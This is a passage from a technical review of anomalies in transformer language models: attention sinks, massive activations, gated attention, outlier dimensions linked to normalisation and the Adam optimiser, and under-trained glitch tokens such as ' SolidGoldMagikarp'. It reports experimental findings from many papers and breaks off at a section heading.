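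Some training settings move the two anomalies in opposite directions. Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation but lowered the sink ratio to 33.8 per cent, and it worsened perplexity to 10.4. Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion raised the sink ratio to 63.3 per cent and lowered the largest activation to 1,848, with a perplexity of 9.5. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the sink ratio a robust proxy for healthy training, but in one of their own runs, keeping the learning rate constant raised the ratio to 56.8 per cent and worsened perplexity to 10.7.

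The weight-decay result conflicts less than it seems with *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. In that paper's experiments, weight decay mostly limits growth. When the researchers removed it near the peak, the typical size of activations kept rising. The massive activation's peak size was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak.

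### Giving heads an off switch

If a head attends to a sink in order to add almost nothing, another way of switching it off should make the sink unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this with gates. The most effective version multiplies the head's output $y_t$ by a factor computed from the current token's normalised vector:

$$y'_t = y_t \odot \sigma(W_g\,\tilde h_t), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

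Each factor lies between 0 and 1. If an entry of $W_g\tilde h_t$ is −4, the gate scales the corresponding output to 1.8 per cent of its value, regardless of where the head attends.

The researchers trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. They tried gates on the queries, the keys, the values, each head's output and the combined output of all heads. Gates on the queries, the keys or the combined output hardly changed perplexity. Gates on the values or each head's output lowered it, but had different effects on the anomalies. The last column of the table gives each layer's largest activation, averaged over layers.

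| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Head output, one factor per coordinate | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| Head output, one factor per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Head output, same factors for all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| Values | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Head output, same factors for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
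| Head output, factors never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

An output gate removes both the sink and the massive activation. A value gate removes most of the massive activation but leaves nearly two thirds of the attention on the first token. This makes sense if sinks serve to switch heads off. A value gate depends on the token that supplies the value, so it can make the first token's value small without a massive activation. But it can't switch a head off for one later token and leave it on for another, so the head still needs a sink.

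The gate in the last row is the best control. It adds as many parameters as the best gate, but it can't reduce an output by more than half, and the sink remains. It still achieves nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity, which means that much of the benefit of gating doesn't come from removing the sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the benefit to the extra non-linearity between the value and output matrices.

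Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed the main result in their 7-billion-weight model. Gates that depended on the current vector reduced the sink ratio to between 4.5 and 6.4 per cent and the largest activation to about 200. Gates that depended only on position left the ratio at 41.1 per cent. A single gate per token, shared by all heads, reduced the largest activation to 316, but the ratio was still 31.2 per cent, presumably because this gate can't switch off one head without switching off the others.

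Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, asked why an output gate should weaken sinks in particular, when it could simply shrink everything. Suppose a sink makes a head add a multiple of one vector $u$ to every token, and let $s_i$ be token $i$'s share, with the squares of the shares summing to 1. If the gate shrinks $u$ by a factor $g_i$ at token $i$, the total squared size of these additions shrinks by

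$$\sum_i s_i^2\,g_i^2 .$$

If a signal's squared size is split equally across ten tokens, a gate of 0.1 at nine of them and 1 at the tenth leaves about 11 per cent of it. But a gate could shrink ordinary signals just as much, and it mostly does. In a gated model with about a billion weights, directions closely aligned with sinks kept 4.7 per cent of their squared size, and weakly aligned directions kept 4.4 per cent. Closely aligned directions shrank more only after Kim and colleagues standardised each coordinate, when they kept 74 per cent and weakly aligned directions kept 94.5 per cent. The gate therefore weakens sinks selectively, but this effect is modest and comes on top of a large general reduction.

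In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a simpler off switch by adding one to softmax's denominator, which amounts to the gpt-oss formula with the learned number $b$ fixed at 0. Three tokens with scores of −5 each get a third of the weight under ordinary softmax, but with this change they get $3e^{-5}/(1+3e^{-5})$, or about 2 per cent, in total. In GPT-2 models with 130 million weights, the change cut the first token's share of attention from 46 to 4 per cent without hurting performance. Some coordinates stayed large at every token, so Kaul and colleagues treated those outlier dimensions as a separate problem.

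### Released models

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares gpt-oss with three other open models on the same texts.

| Model | Built-in off switch | Sink at the first token | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | None | Strong | Yes, above 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Output gate | Weaker | No; largest value 38.5 |
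| gpt-oss | Learned sink term | Practically none | No |

These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone couldn't show what the off switches do. But it agrees with the controlled experiments and shows that the results carry over to models people use. Later Qwen models kept the gates, including Qwen3.5, which has them in its softmax attention layers. DeepSeek-V4 is a partial exception to the pattern because its first token can remain a sink.

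### Whether training needs large values

Qiu, Huang and colleagues nevertheless argue that outliers serve an essential function. A very large value makes normalisation shrink everything else in the vector, so a model can use it to control the size of its other activations. They call this outlier-driven rescaling and tested it in models with 2 billion weights trained on 120 billion tokens. Training diverged when they capped every value in the residual stream at 100. With a cap of 1,000, training did not diverge, but the loss spiked frequently and ended at 1.970, compared with 1.964 without a cap. Once they added output gates to attention, the model could be trained even with a cap of 10, reaching a loss of 1.960, compared with 1.957 without a cap.

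The DynamicTanh result from Qiu, Huang and colleagues seems to contradict that of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Without gates, Qiu, Huang and colleagues' DynamicTanh model reached a loss of 2.216, so its perplexity was about 29 per cent higher than the ordinary model's. The learning rates may explain much of the disagreement. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained their ordinary model at a rate of 0.0043, but DynamicTanh worked only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for both. DynamicTanh may therefore match normalisation at low learning rates and fall behind because it can't be trained at higher ones.

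But fast training doesn't require massive activations. When Qiu, Wang and colleagues doubled the learning rate of a 48-layer model, its perplexity worsened from 7.421 to 9.195. Adding output normalisation, which suppresses massive activations, brought it back to 7.407, and an output gate brought it to 7.325. These experiments suggest that fast training needs some way to rescale activations, and that massive activations are only one way to do it. Qiu, Huang and colleagues say it is an open question why rescaling matters so much.

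### Gradients from sinks

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, reverse the usual causal order. In their account, sinks come first, and massive activations develop during training to protect the model from a side effect. Attention weights carry values forward, and they also carry gradients backward. If $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, the gradient at the sink's value vector is

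$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L = \sum_{t\ge s}\alpha_{t,s}\,g_t .$$

If 1,000 later tokens each give the sink 60 per cent of their attention, and their gradients point the same way, the sink receives 600 times the gradient of one token. Real gradients partly cancel, but in models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues found that the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. They call this a gradient sink. A massive activation shrinks this gradient as it passes back through RMSNorm.

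To test this, they gave the model another way to weaken those gradients, called V-scale. It replaces each value vector with

$$\hat v = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2+C}\,v ,$$

which leaves long vectors nearly unchanged and shrinks short ones, along with most of their gradients. Sinks usually have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. In a model with 300 million weights, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The massive activations shrank substantially, but the sinks remained.

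V-scale also changes what the heads output, and that change could have been what shrank the massive activations. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a model in which the values stayed the same and only their gradients changed. Massive activations still shrank, which is good evidence that gradients flowing through sinks help to produce them during training. The result is also another case of sinks without massive activations. In a model with a billion weights, V-scale performed about as well as the ordinary design on standard tests.

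*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* checked the protective effect by removing large coordinates from the sink token one at a time, in a model with 51 million weights. The gradient changed in inverse proportion to the vector's length, as Chen and colleagues' theory predicts, but removing the largest coordinate changed that length by only about 5 per cent. The theory can explain why the vector is long, but not why so much of its length is in a few coordinates. Chance largely determines which coordinates these are, since three versions of Pythia-410M with different random seeds had none of their top three in common.

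The models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained only on long contexts are harder to reconcile with the theory. Weaker sinks should produce weaker gradients and therefore smaller massive activations, but these models had few sinks and the largest massive activations of all. Either their first tokens still receive large gradients from much later tokens, or something else can also make the activations grow.

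Kim and colleagues applied the gradient account to gated attention. A gate that blocks 90 per cent of a head's output also blocks 90 per cent of the gradient passing back through it, even if the attention weights stay the same. In a model with the Pythia-410M design, gating cut the first token's average attention from 8.4 to 1.3 per cent, its value gradient from 25.4 to 5.67 times the average, and the largest activation from 320 to 67.4. Because all three fell together, this doesn't show which caused which. Chen and colleagues' gradient-only experiment is better evidence about cause because it left the sinks in place.

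### Two kinds of mixing

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes that sinks and massive activations both keep tokens from mixing too much. Sinks would reduce mixing among the ordinary tokens, as Barbero and colleagues had argued, while massive activations would reduce mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens. The claim about massive activations is consistent with RMSNorm nearly erasing the first token's own content.

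The paper's most informative experiment suppresses massive activations entirely, then removes the sink's value vector, and the sinks come back. A likely reason is that without massive activations, attending to the first token would harmfully add its content to all other tokens, and removing the value vector prevents this. On this reading, a sink must contribute little that varies with the text, and a massive activation is one way to ensure this. Value gates and V-scale are other ways, which would explain why sinks survive in models that use them.

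The paper also says its theory explains how gates can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. Value gates do this, but output gates largely remove both.

### Hybrid models

Some recent models use softmax attention in only a few layers and linear attention in the rest. Linear attention summarises the earlier text in a state of fixed size and doesn't have to distribute a fixed total of attention among tokens. If massive activations serve softmax attention, they should appear near the softmax layers.

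Sinks and massive activations do need each other, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In models with one softmax layer in every twelve, the sink token's largest activation peaked immediately before the softmax layer in at least 99.4 per cent of cases, and mostly disappeared afterwards. In one model traced in detail, layer 11 wrote the large value, and layer 12 used the token as a sink and then cancelled most of the value. In models with more softmax layers, the activation persisted from one softmax layer to the next, and with enough of them it resembled the long plateau in Llama 2 7B. Twelve released models, including versions of Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5, showed the same pattern.

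Su, Sun and colleagues trained small hybrid models, each with a single softmax layer at a different depth, to rule out the possibility that the spike favors a certain depth. The spike moved with the softmax layer. So although sinks and massive activations can exist separately, ordinary training produces massive activations where softmax attention can use them. Adding output gates to the softmax layers made the spikes much smaller but left a weak peak in the same place.

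The researchers also tested how far trained hybrids depend on these spikes. In six models, they set the first token's four largest coordinates to zero before each softmax layer. Average accuracy on ten tests fell from 51.6 to 29.4 per cent. Accuracy fell most at finding a specific item in a long text, from 36.9 to 4.3 per cent on the hardest such test, while accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell only from 70.1 to 66.8 per cent. In two of the models, they set four random coordinates to zero instead, which did little harm.

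As in Llama 2 7B, zeroing the spikes could do damage by making the token's other content larger after normalisation. Su, Sun and colleagues checked this by keeping the normalisation divisor at its original value, and substantial losses remained. These trained models therefore need the spikes, in the first sense of necessity. This doesn't show whether a hybrid needs them at all. The small gated hybrids would be a good place to test that, because their spikes were already much weaker.

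## Outlier dimensions: coordinates that are large for every token

Outlier dimensions can occur without attention sinks or massive activations. The open model gpt-oss has almost none of either, yet Qiu, Huang and colleagues found that a few coordinates of its residual stream are much larger than the rest at token after token. In Qwen3-Next, coordinate 1572 is an outlier dimension. When they trained a model with linear attention instead of softmax attention, the massive activations disappeared but the outlier dimensions remained.

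### A definition from engineering

Outlier dimensions distort measures of similarity between vectors, but researchers first took a practical interest in them because they interfere with quantisation. Quantisation saves memory by storing a model's numbers at low precision. A simple 8-bit method divides a vector's range into 127 equal steps on either side of zero and rounds each entry to the nearest step. If the largest entry is 2, the steps are 0.016 apart, and an entry of 0.2 becomes 0.205. If the largest entry is 60, the steps are 0.47 apart, and 0.2 becomes zero.

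Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, met this problem in models with billions of weights. They count a coordinate as an outlier dimension if it holds values of magnitude 6 or more in at least 25 per cent of layers and for at least 6 per cent of tokens. They chose these thresholds empirically, not from theory. Keeping every coordinate with a value of magnitude 6 or more at 16-bit precision was enough to stop the damage from quantisation, and the two percentages were set so that the smallest model would have exactly one outlier dimension. In a model with 13 billion weights, simple 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08. Keeping the outlier dimensions, of which there were at most seven, at 16-bit precision brought it back to 12.45.

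Massive activations hardly affect this criterion because they occur at so few tokens. In Llama 2 7B, they occur at two tokens, which is 0.05 per cent of a 4,096-token text. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the criterion to 100 texts and found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which had massive activations. But the two sets can overlap in other models. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinate 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most others.

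A fixed threshold of 6 only makes sense if models have activations of similar overall size. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, found it too high to pick out a single coordinate in the models they trained. A common alternative is kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme entries dominate a vector:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^4}{\big(\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2\big)^2},$$

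where $\mu$ is the mean of the $d$ entries. If 4,096 entries follow a normal distribution with a typical size of 1, the kurtosis is about 3. Changing one of them to 60 raises it to about 900. Kurtosis ignores the vector's overall length, so the same long vector can score 900 or 3 depending on whether its length lies in one coordinate or is spread over all of them.

### Forty-eight weights in BERT

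Early evidence came from BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words. Each of BERT-base's 12 layers ends with LayerNorm, an older method similar to RMSNorm, which multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale and then adds a learned bias. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates whose scale and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. They found two among the 768, coordinates 308 and 381.

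Setting their scales and biases to zero changes 48 of about 110 million weights, or 0.00004 per cent. This raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53, equivalent to raising perplexity on the masked words from 10 to 93. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the same treatment raised perplexity from 7 to about 2,600. Zeroing equally many random coordinates had almost no effect. Zeroing the 24 largest biases in BERT-base, wherever they were, along with their scales, raised the loss only to 3.42, so the damage depends on zeroing the same coordinate in layer after layer, not just on removing large numbers.

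Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT for particular language tests before zeroing the two coordinates. The sentence similarity score fell by 44.1 points, from 88.8. The effect of each coordinate depended on the test. Zeroing 308 alone lowered the sentence similarity score by 23.4 points and the grammar score by 2.2, while zeroing 381 alone lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2.

When the researchers zeroed both coordinates before fine-tuning, no score fell by more than 2.9 points. Kovaleva and colleagues acknowledge that even a BERT with random weights can learn these tests fairly well, so this result is weak evidence of what the coordinates contribute to predicting text.

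Qiu, Huang and colleagues suggest that BERT's outliers largely correspond to massive activations, which fits the outliers' connection with attention to special tokens. However, Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values at these coordinates for up to 95 per cent of tokens, so these are outlier dimensions by any of the usual definitions.

### The apparent jump at 6.7 billion weights

Dettmers and colleagues examined ten GPT-style models with up to 13 billion weights. Between 6 and 6.7 billion weights, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65 to 100 per cent, and the share of tokens with outliers from 35 to 75 per cent. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six coordinates. Zeroing the outlier coordinates raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent, while zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by 0.1 per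 cent.

The same paper contains good reasons to doubt that the outliers appear suddenly once a model is big enough. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted them against perplexity instead of size, the increase was smooth. The models on either side of the jump in the plot against size also came from different developers. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, is from EleutherAI, and the model with 6.7 billion is from Meta, so a difference in training could have produced the jump.

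Ahmadian and colleagues tested this by training models with 6 billion weights that differed only in their training settings. 8-bit quantisation lowered average performance by 0.09 per cent in a model trained with a weight decay of 0.1, and by 1.36 per cent in one trained with 0.001. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, made models more robust to quantisation, while dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, made them less robust. Rounding errors were 6.9 times larger in a model trained in the fp16 number format than in one trained in bf16, another 16-bit format that covers a wider range of values. Using the best settings, they trained a model with 52 billion weights whose performance fell by at most 0.26 per cent after quantisation. Meta's OPT-66B, the nearest OPT model in size, had lost about 42 per cent.

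So size alone doesn't make a model fragile. But these experiments measured damage from quantisation, which a model can tolerate while still having mild outlier dimensions. Size does seem to strengthen outliers under an ordinary training recipe. In GPT-2-style models trained by Kaul and colleagues, average kurtosis at tokens after the first rose from 78 with 60 million weights to 352 with 1.4 billion. *S2D* (2026) reports a similar trend across three generations of image encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and traces the outliers to the few strongest directions in the weight matrices. Those three models also differ in their training objectives, so the comparison is less controlled than the paper suggests.

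### Frequent words

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that the values in BERT's coordinates 308 and 381 correlate with how often the token appeared in the training data, much more strongly than values in random coordinates do. For 381, the correlation was strongest in the middle layers, where removing the coordinate also did the most harm. For 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but removing the coordinate hurt word prediction most in the later layers. If 308 were important because it encodes frequency, both effects should have been strongest in the same layers.

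Evidence from other kinds of data is mixed. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, whose vocabularies have only 30 to 40 entries. But they found two in a vision transformer, and removing both lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5 to 84.9 per cent. Image patches don't come from a vocabulary, so skewed word frequencies can't be a general cause of outlier dimensions.

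*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) makes a better case that outlier dimensions serve to predict frequent tokens. The researchers studied the last layer of eight GPT-style models and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value was among the most extreme 1 per cent of all values in the layer. Pythia-12B has 36 outliers among its 5,120 coordinates. Zeroing them lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When the researchers zeroed all the other coordinates instead, the model predicted only 195 different tokens and chose "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts.

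The outlier dimensions add about 5 to the score of "the", whether or not "the" is a sensible continuation. In the final softmax, this multiplies the odds of "the" over a token without the boost by $e^5$, or about 148. When the model correctly predicts "States", the boost is still there, but the other 5,084 coordinates outweigh it. The outlier dimensions thus supply a default guess that the rest of the vector corrects.

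Five of the eight models behave like this. Among the other three, zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered performance by less than half a percentage point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, and made predictions less varied in Stable-12B. The results also conflict with those for BERT, which predicts *more* frequent words without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues attribute this to differences in models and definitions. Most of the last-layer outliers they studied are not outliers in earlier layers, so they probably have a different function from the outliers that persist across BERT's layers.

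The timing also suggests that models come to use outlier dimensions to favour common words, but that the dimensions first arise for some other reason. After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B had only one outlier dimension but already over-predicted "the" and "and", so it was initially favouring common words in another way. Large numbers of outliers appeared only around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them did not greatly harm performance until later still.

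### Why the length falls on particular axes

A constant push towards "the" could lie along any direction in Pythia-12B's 5,120-dimensional space. In a vector of length 60 pointing in a random direction, the typical coordinate would have a size of only about $60/\sqrt{5120} \approx 0.84$. The residual stream has almost no privileged coordinates by design, so there is little architectural reason for the length to concentrate in a few of them.

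Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, searched for what breaks this symmetry in a model with 200 million weights. They first gave the normalisation step a single learned scale instead of one per coordinate, which removed the only part of the step that treats coordinates differently, but the outliers remained. They then applied a random rotation to the trained model to check whether it relied on how computers round numbers in each coordinate, and its loss barely changed.

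Their most informative experiment placed a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks throughout training. The model learned just as well. Kurtosis in the residual stream fell to almost exactly 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks' weights use. When every block had its own rotation, the outliers nearly vanished there too, again without hurting performance. Large values on particular axes are evidently a side effect of training, not something the model needs. By elimination, the researchers provisionally attributed them to Adam, the standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights).

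For each weight $\theta_i$, Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of the gradient and a running average $v_i$ of its square, and applies the change

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) simply uses $-\eta$ times the gradient.

Suppose two weights belong to different coordinates. The gradient of the first is always 0.01. The gradient of the second alternates between 1.01 and −0.99, so it has the same average but is very noisy. SGD moves both weights equally far on average. Adam divides the first average by 0.01 and the second by about 1, so it moves the first weight 100 times as far.

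If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the noise falls equally on both new axes, and the average gradient lies entirely along one of them. Adam therefore moves along that axis, which changes both original weights by the same amount. The loss and the gradients are the same as before, but with the original axes one weight changes faster than the other. This shows how Adam can favour a coordinate, but not that differences in noise cause the outliers in real models.

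Direct comparisons confirm that the optimiser matters. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-weight model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD with momentum. Kurtosis rose more than 100 above the normal value of 3 under Adam but stayed at about 3 under SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They leave open exactly how Adam aligns large values with the axes.

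Kaul and colleagues designed an optimiser, OrthoAdam, to keep Adam's speed without its bias toward the model's own axes. At the start of training, it draws a fixed random rotation $Q$ for each set of weights. At every step, it multiplies the gradient by $Q$, computes Adam's averages and update in the rotated coordinates, and multiplies the update by $Q^\top$ to rotate it back. This is the 45-degree turn from the example, in many more dimensions. In GPT-2-style models with 1.4 billion weights, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together cut kurtosis at tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0, with perplexity practically unchanged. Storing the weights at 4 bits raised the ordinary model's perplexity from 13.4 to about 3,578, but raised the new model's only from 13.3 to 13.6.

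### What normalisation contributes

Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimisers the primary cause of outlier activations, but their own control experiments point to a second cause. The models in the table each have 130 million weights and use the modified softmax.

| Learned scales in normalisation | Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per coordinate | Adam | 230.4 | 26.6 |
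| A single scale | Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| One per coordinate | OrthoAdam | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| A single scale | OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| A single scale | SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |

Switching to OrthoAdam didn't remove the outliers when each coordinate had its own scale, because such scales give the architecture preferred axes that rotating the optimiser doesn't remove. In these models, either Adam or the separate scales alone produced outliers, and removing both eliminated them. This explains why Elhage and colleagues still saw outliers after removing the separate scales, since they were still using Adam.

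Separate scales don't always bring the outliers back. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with ordinary LayerNorm, which has separate scales, using SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in rotated coordinates learned from the gradients. The model's kurtosis was 5.1, compared with 61.4 under Adam at the same learning rate. SOAP's learned rotations may work better than random ones, but He and colleagues also measure kurtosis differently, from each coordinate's typical size across many tokens, so their figures are not directly comparable with those for random rotations.

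He and colleagues also removed the normalisation of block inputs, and kept training stable by shrinking each block's contribution and normalising only queries and keys. In a model with 7 billion weights trained with Adam, kurtosis peaked below 10, while in an ordinary pre-norm model it exceeded 600. The two models predicted text equally well. Adam alone therefore does not produce the large outliers, and normalisation apparently contributes to them even when its scales favour no axis.

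Their explanation starts from how similar the tokens' vectors are to one another. Let $X$ hold the vectors of $n$ tokens as rows, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then, using their version of kurtosis,

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \frac{1}{n^2d}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(X^\top X\big)_{ij}^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{n^2d}\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\,(x_\alpha\cdot x_\beta)^2 .$$

The right-hand side grows as the tokens' vectors become more alike, and reaches $d$ when they are identical. The left-hand side must then grow too, either through kurtosis or through correlations between coordinates. Suppose there are two coordinates and every token has the vector $(1, 1)$. The right-hand side is 2 and the kurtosis is 1. Rotating that vector by 45 degrees gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which leaves the right-hand side at 2 but raises the kurtosis to 2.

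Similar tokens therefore allow large outliers but don't guarantee them. In a pre-norm model with 1.2 billion weights, the layer with the highest kurtosis also had the most similar tokens, and both measures peaked at about the same time in training. He et al. add that the connection depends on whether the optimiser works coordinate by coordinate. Plausibly, training gives the tokens a large shared component, which Adam tends to place on a few axes.

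### A use for the shared component

Qiu, Huang and colleagues' rescaling hypothesis is that tokens share a large component because models use large values to shrink the rest of the vector in normalisation. For outlier dimensions, the best evidence is in the learned normalisation scales. In one of their models, coordinate 304 was large at every token. The scale stayed near 1 for most coordinates but fell as low as 0.004 for coordinate 304.

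If 4,095 entries have size 1 and the outlier is 60, RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary entries to 0.73 and the outlier to 44. A scale of 0.004 then reduces the outlier to 0.18, so later blocks receive almost nothing from the coordinate itself. Coordinate 304 could therefore count as an outlier before normalisation but not after it, so studies that measure at different points may disagree about which coordinates qualify.

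If the purpose of the outliers is rescaling, another way to rescale should make them unnecessary. Qiu, Huang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream by a learned vector just before normalisation, which lets the model enlarge a coordinate there without storing a large value. In a model with 2 billion weights and gated attention, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640. A gate after each normalisation step, which can shrink entries directly, lowered it to 430. The loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.954 with the vector and 1.951 with the gate. In a model with 24 billion weights, the gate also raised the average score on eleven benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8.

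These models used Adam throughout, so Adam does not inevitably produce large outliers. The rotation experiments also don't refute the rescaling hypothesis. RMSNorm responds to a vector's total length, whichever axes it lies along, so a shared component spread over every coordinate could do the rescaling just as well. In Kaul and colleagues' largest model, the biggest activation after the first token averaged 7,051 with the standard design and 132 with the new one. A component of length 7,051 spread evenly over 2,000 coordinates would have a value of only about 158 in each, so most of that drop could come from spreading the component out rather than shrinking it. One could test this by looking for a shared direction in a model trained with OrthoAdam, removing it, and checking whether the model fails as BERT did.

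## Anomalous tokens: vocabulary entries that make models misbehave

In many models, outlier dimensions push predictions towards the most common tokens. Most glitch tokens, by contrast, are vocabulary entries that hardly ever appeared in training. The problem starts in the embedding table, before any attention head or feed-forward block runs.

### The 2023 discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding these tokens by accident. They were developing a way to generate prompts that relied on tokens with related meanings having nearby embeddings. To check this, they sorted the embeddings of GPT-2 and the open model GPT-J into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. They expected typical members. Instead, run after run returned the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint",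 which usually weren't even in the cluster. (The leading spaces are part of the tokens.)

Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that the anomalous tokens had the shortest embedding vectors. They then guessed that the tokens lay closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. This was right for GPT-J, where " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.06 from the average, while the mean distance is 1.0. It also held for the smallest GPT-2 model, but *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports the opposite for the largest, where the anomalous tokens are among the farthest from the average.

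When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception". An older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, gave evasive answers, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user. Even with random sampling off, it responded to " guiActiveUn" with "You are a banana" about as often as "You are not a robot". Rumbelow and Watkins guess that the two replies had almost equal scores, so rounding errors decided between them.

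They then tested the whole vocabulary on davinci-instruct-beta and the suspects on ChatGPT, which left 374 problematic tokens. They classed about 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The second group is mostly word fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

In a test reported in the follow-up post, GPT-J was given three examples of correct repetition and then repeated only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, but all of 100 English words and all of 100 nonsense strings. The nonsense strings were presumably new to the model too, but the tokeniser splits such strings into several familiar tokens. The trouble therefore comes when an unfamiliar string is a single token, not from unfamiliarity alone.

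### How an entry goes untrained

Developers first build the tokeniser by running byte-pair encoding on a sample of text, which gives each sufficiently frequent string its own vocabulary entry. For example, Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, suggests that " davidjl" comes from a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. Developers then train the model on a different, usually more carefully filtered collection. If that collection leaves out the counting forum, " davidjl" remains in the vocabulary but hardly ever occurs in the training text.

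Byte-pair encoding also creates entries that are rarely used because of later merges. It has to form " TheNitrome" before " TheNitromeFan", and it keeps both. The tokeniser uses the longer entry whenever the full name occurs, so the shorter one rarely appears. A string can also get an entry because a single document repeats it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several entries in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, to one document that repeats a run-together "Lorem ipsum" to demonstrate long variable names in Java.

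What happens to such an entry in training depends on which table it is in. The input embedding $e_i$ of token $i$ gets a gradient only when the token appears in the text. At every other step, only weight decay can change it:

$$e_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,e_i ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay strength. With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, an absent token's vector shrinks to about 5 per cent of its initial length after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, it keeps its random initial value. Either way, training never gives later layers a reason to treat the vector as any particular word. The rare characters that fail to develop massive activations in Llama 2 7B have embeddings of this kind.

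The output matrix does change at every step, because the final softmax involves the whole vocabulary. If $h$ is the model's last vector and $p_i$ the probability it gives token $i$, the gradient for that token's output row is

$$\nabla_{w_i}\mathcal L = (p_i - y_i)\,h ,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For an absent token, $y_i$ is always 0, so every update pushes its row away from $h$. All absent tokens get similar pushes, and their rows end up pointing in a similar direction, which gives them very low scores in any context. To repeat such a token, a model has to interpret a vector that training never shaped and then choose an output that training has consistently suppressed.

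GPT-2 uses a single table for both purposes, so these pushes also move its input embeddings. This may help explain why the anomalous tokens can lie either near the average embedding or far from it. In the largest GPT-2 model, about twenty of the farthest tokens are between 3.32 and 3.34 from the average. In the smallest, about twenty of the nearest are between 1.53 and 1.54 away. Such similar distances suggest that each model's absent tokens are close together, but that their location differs between models. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that differences in initial values were responsible.

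### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

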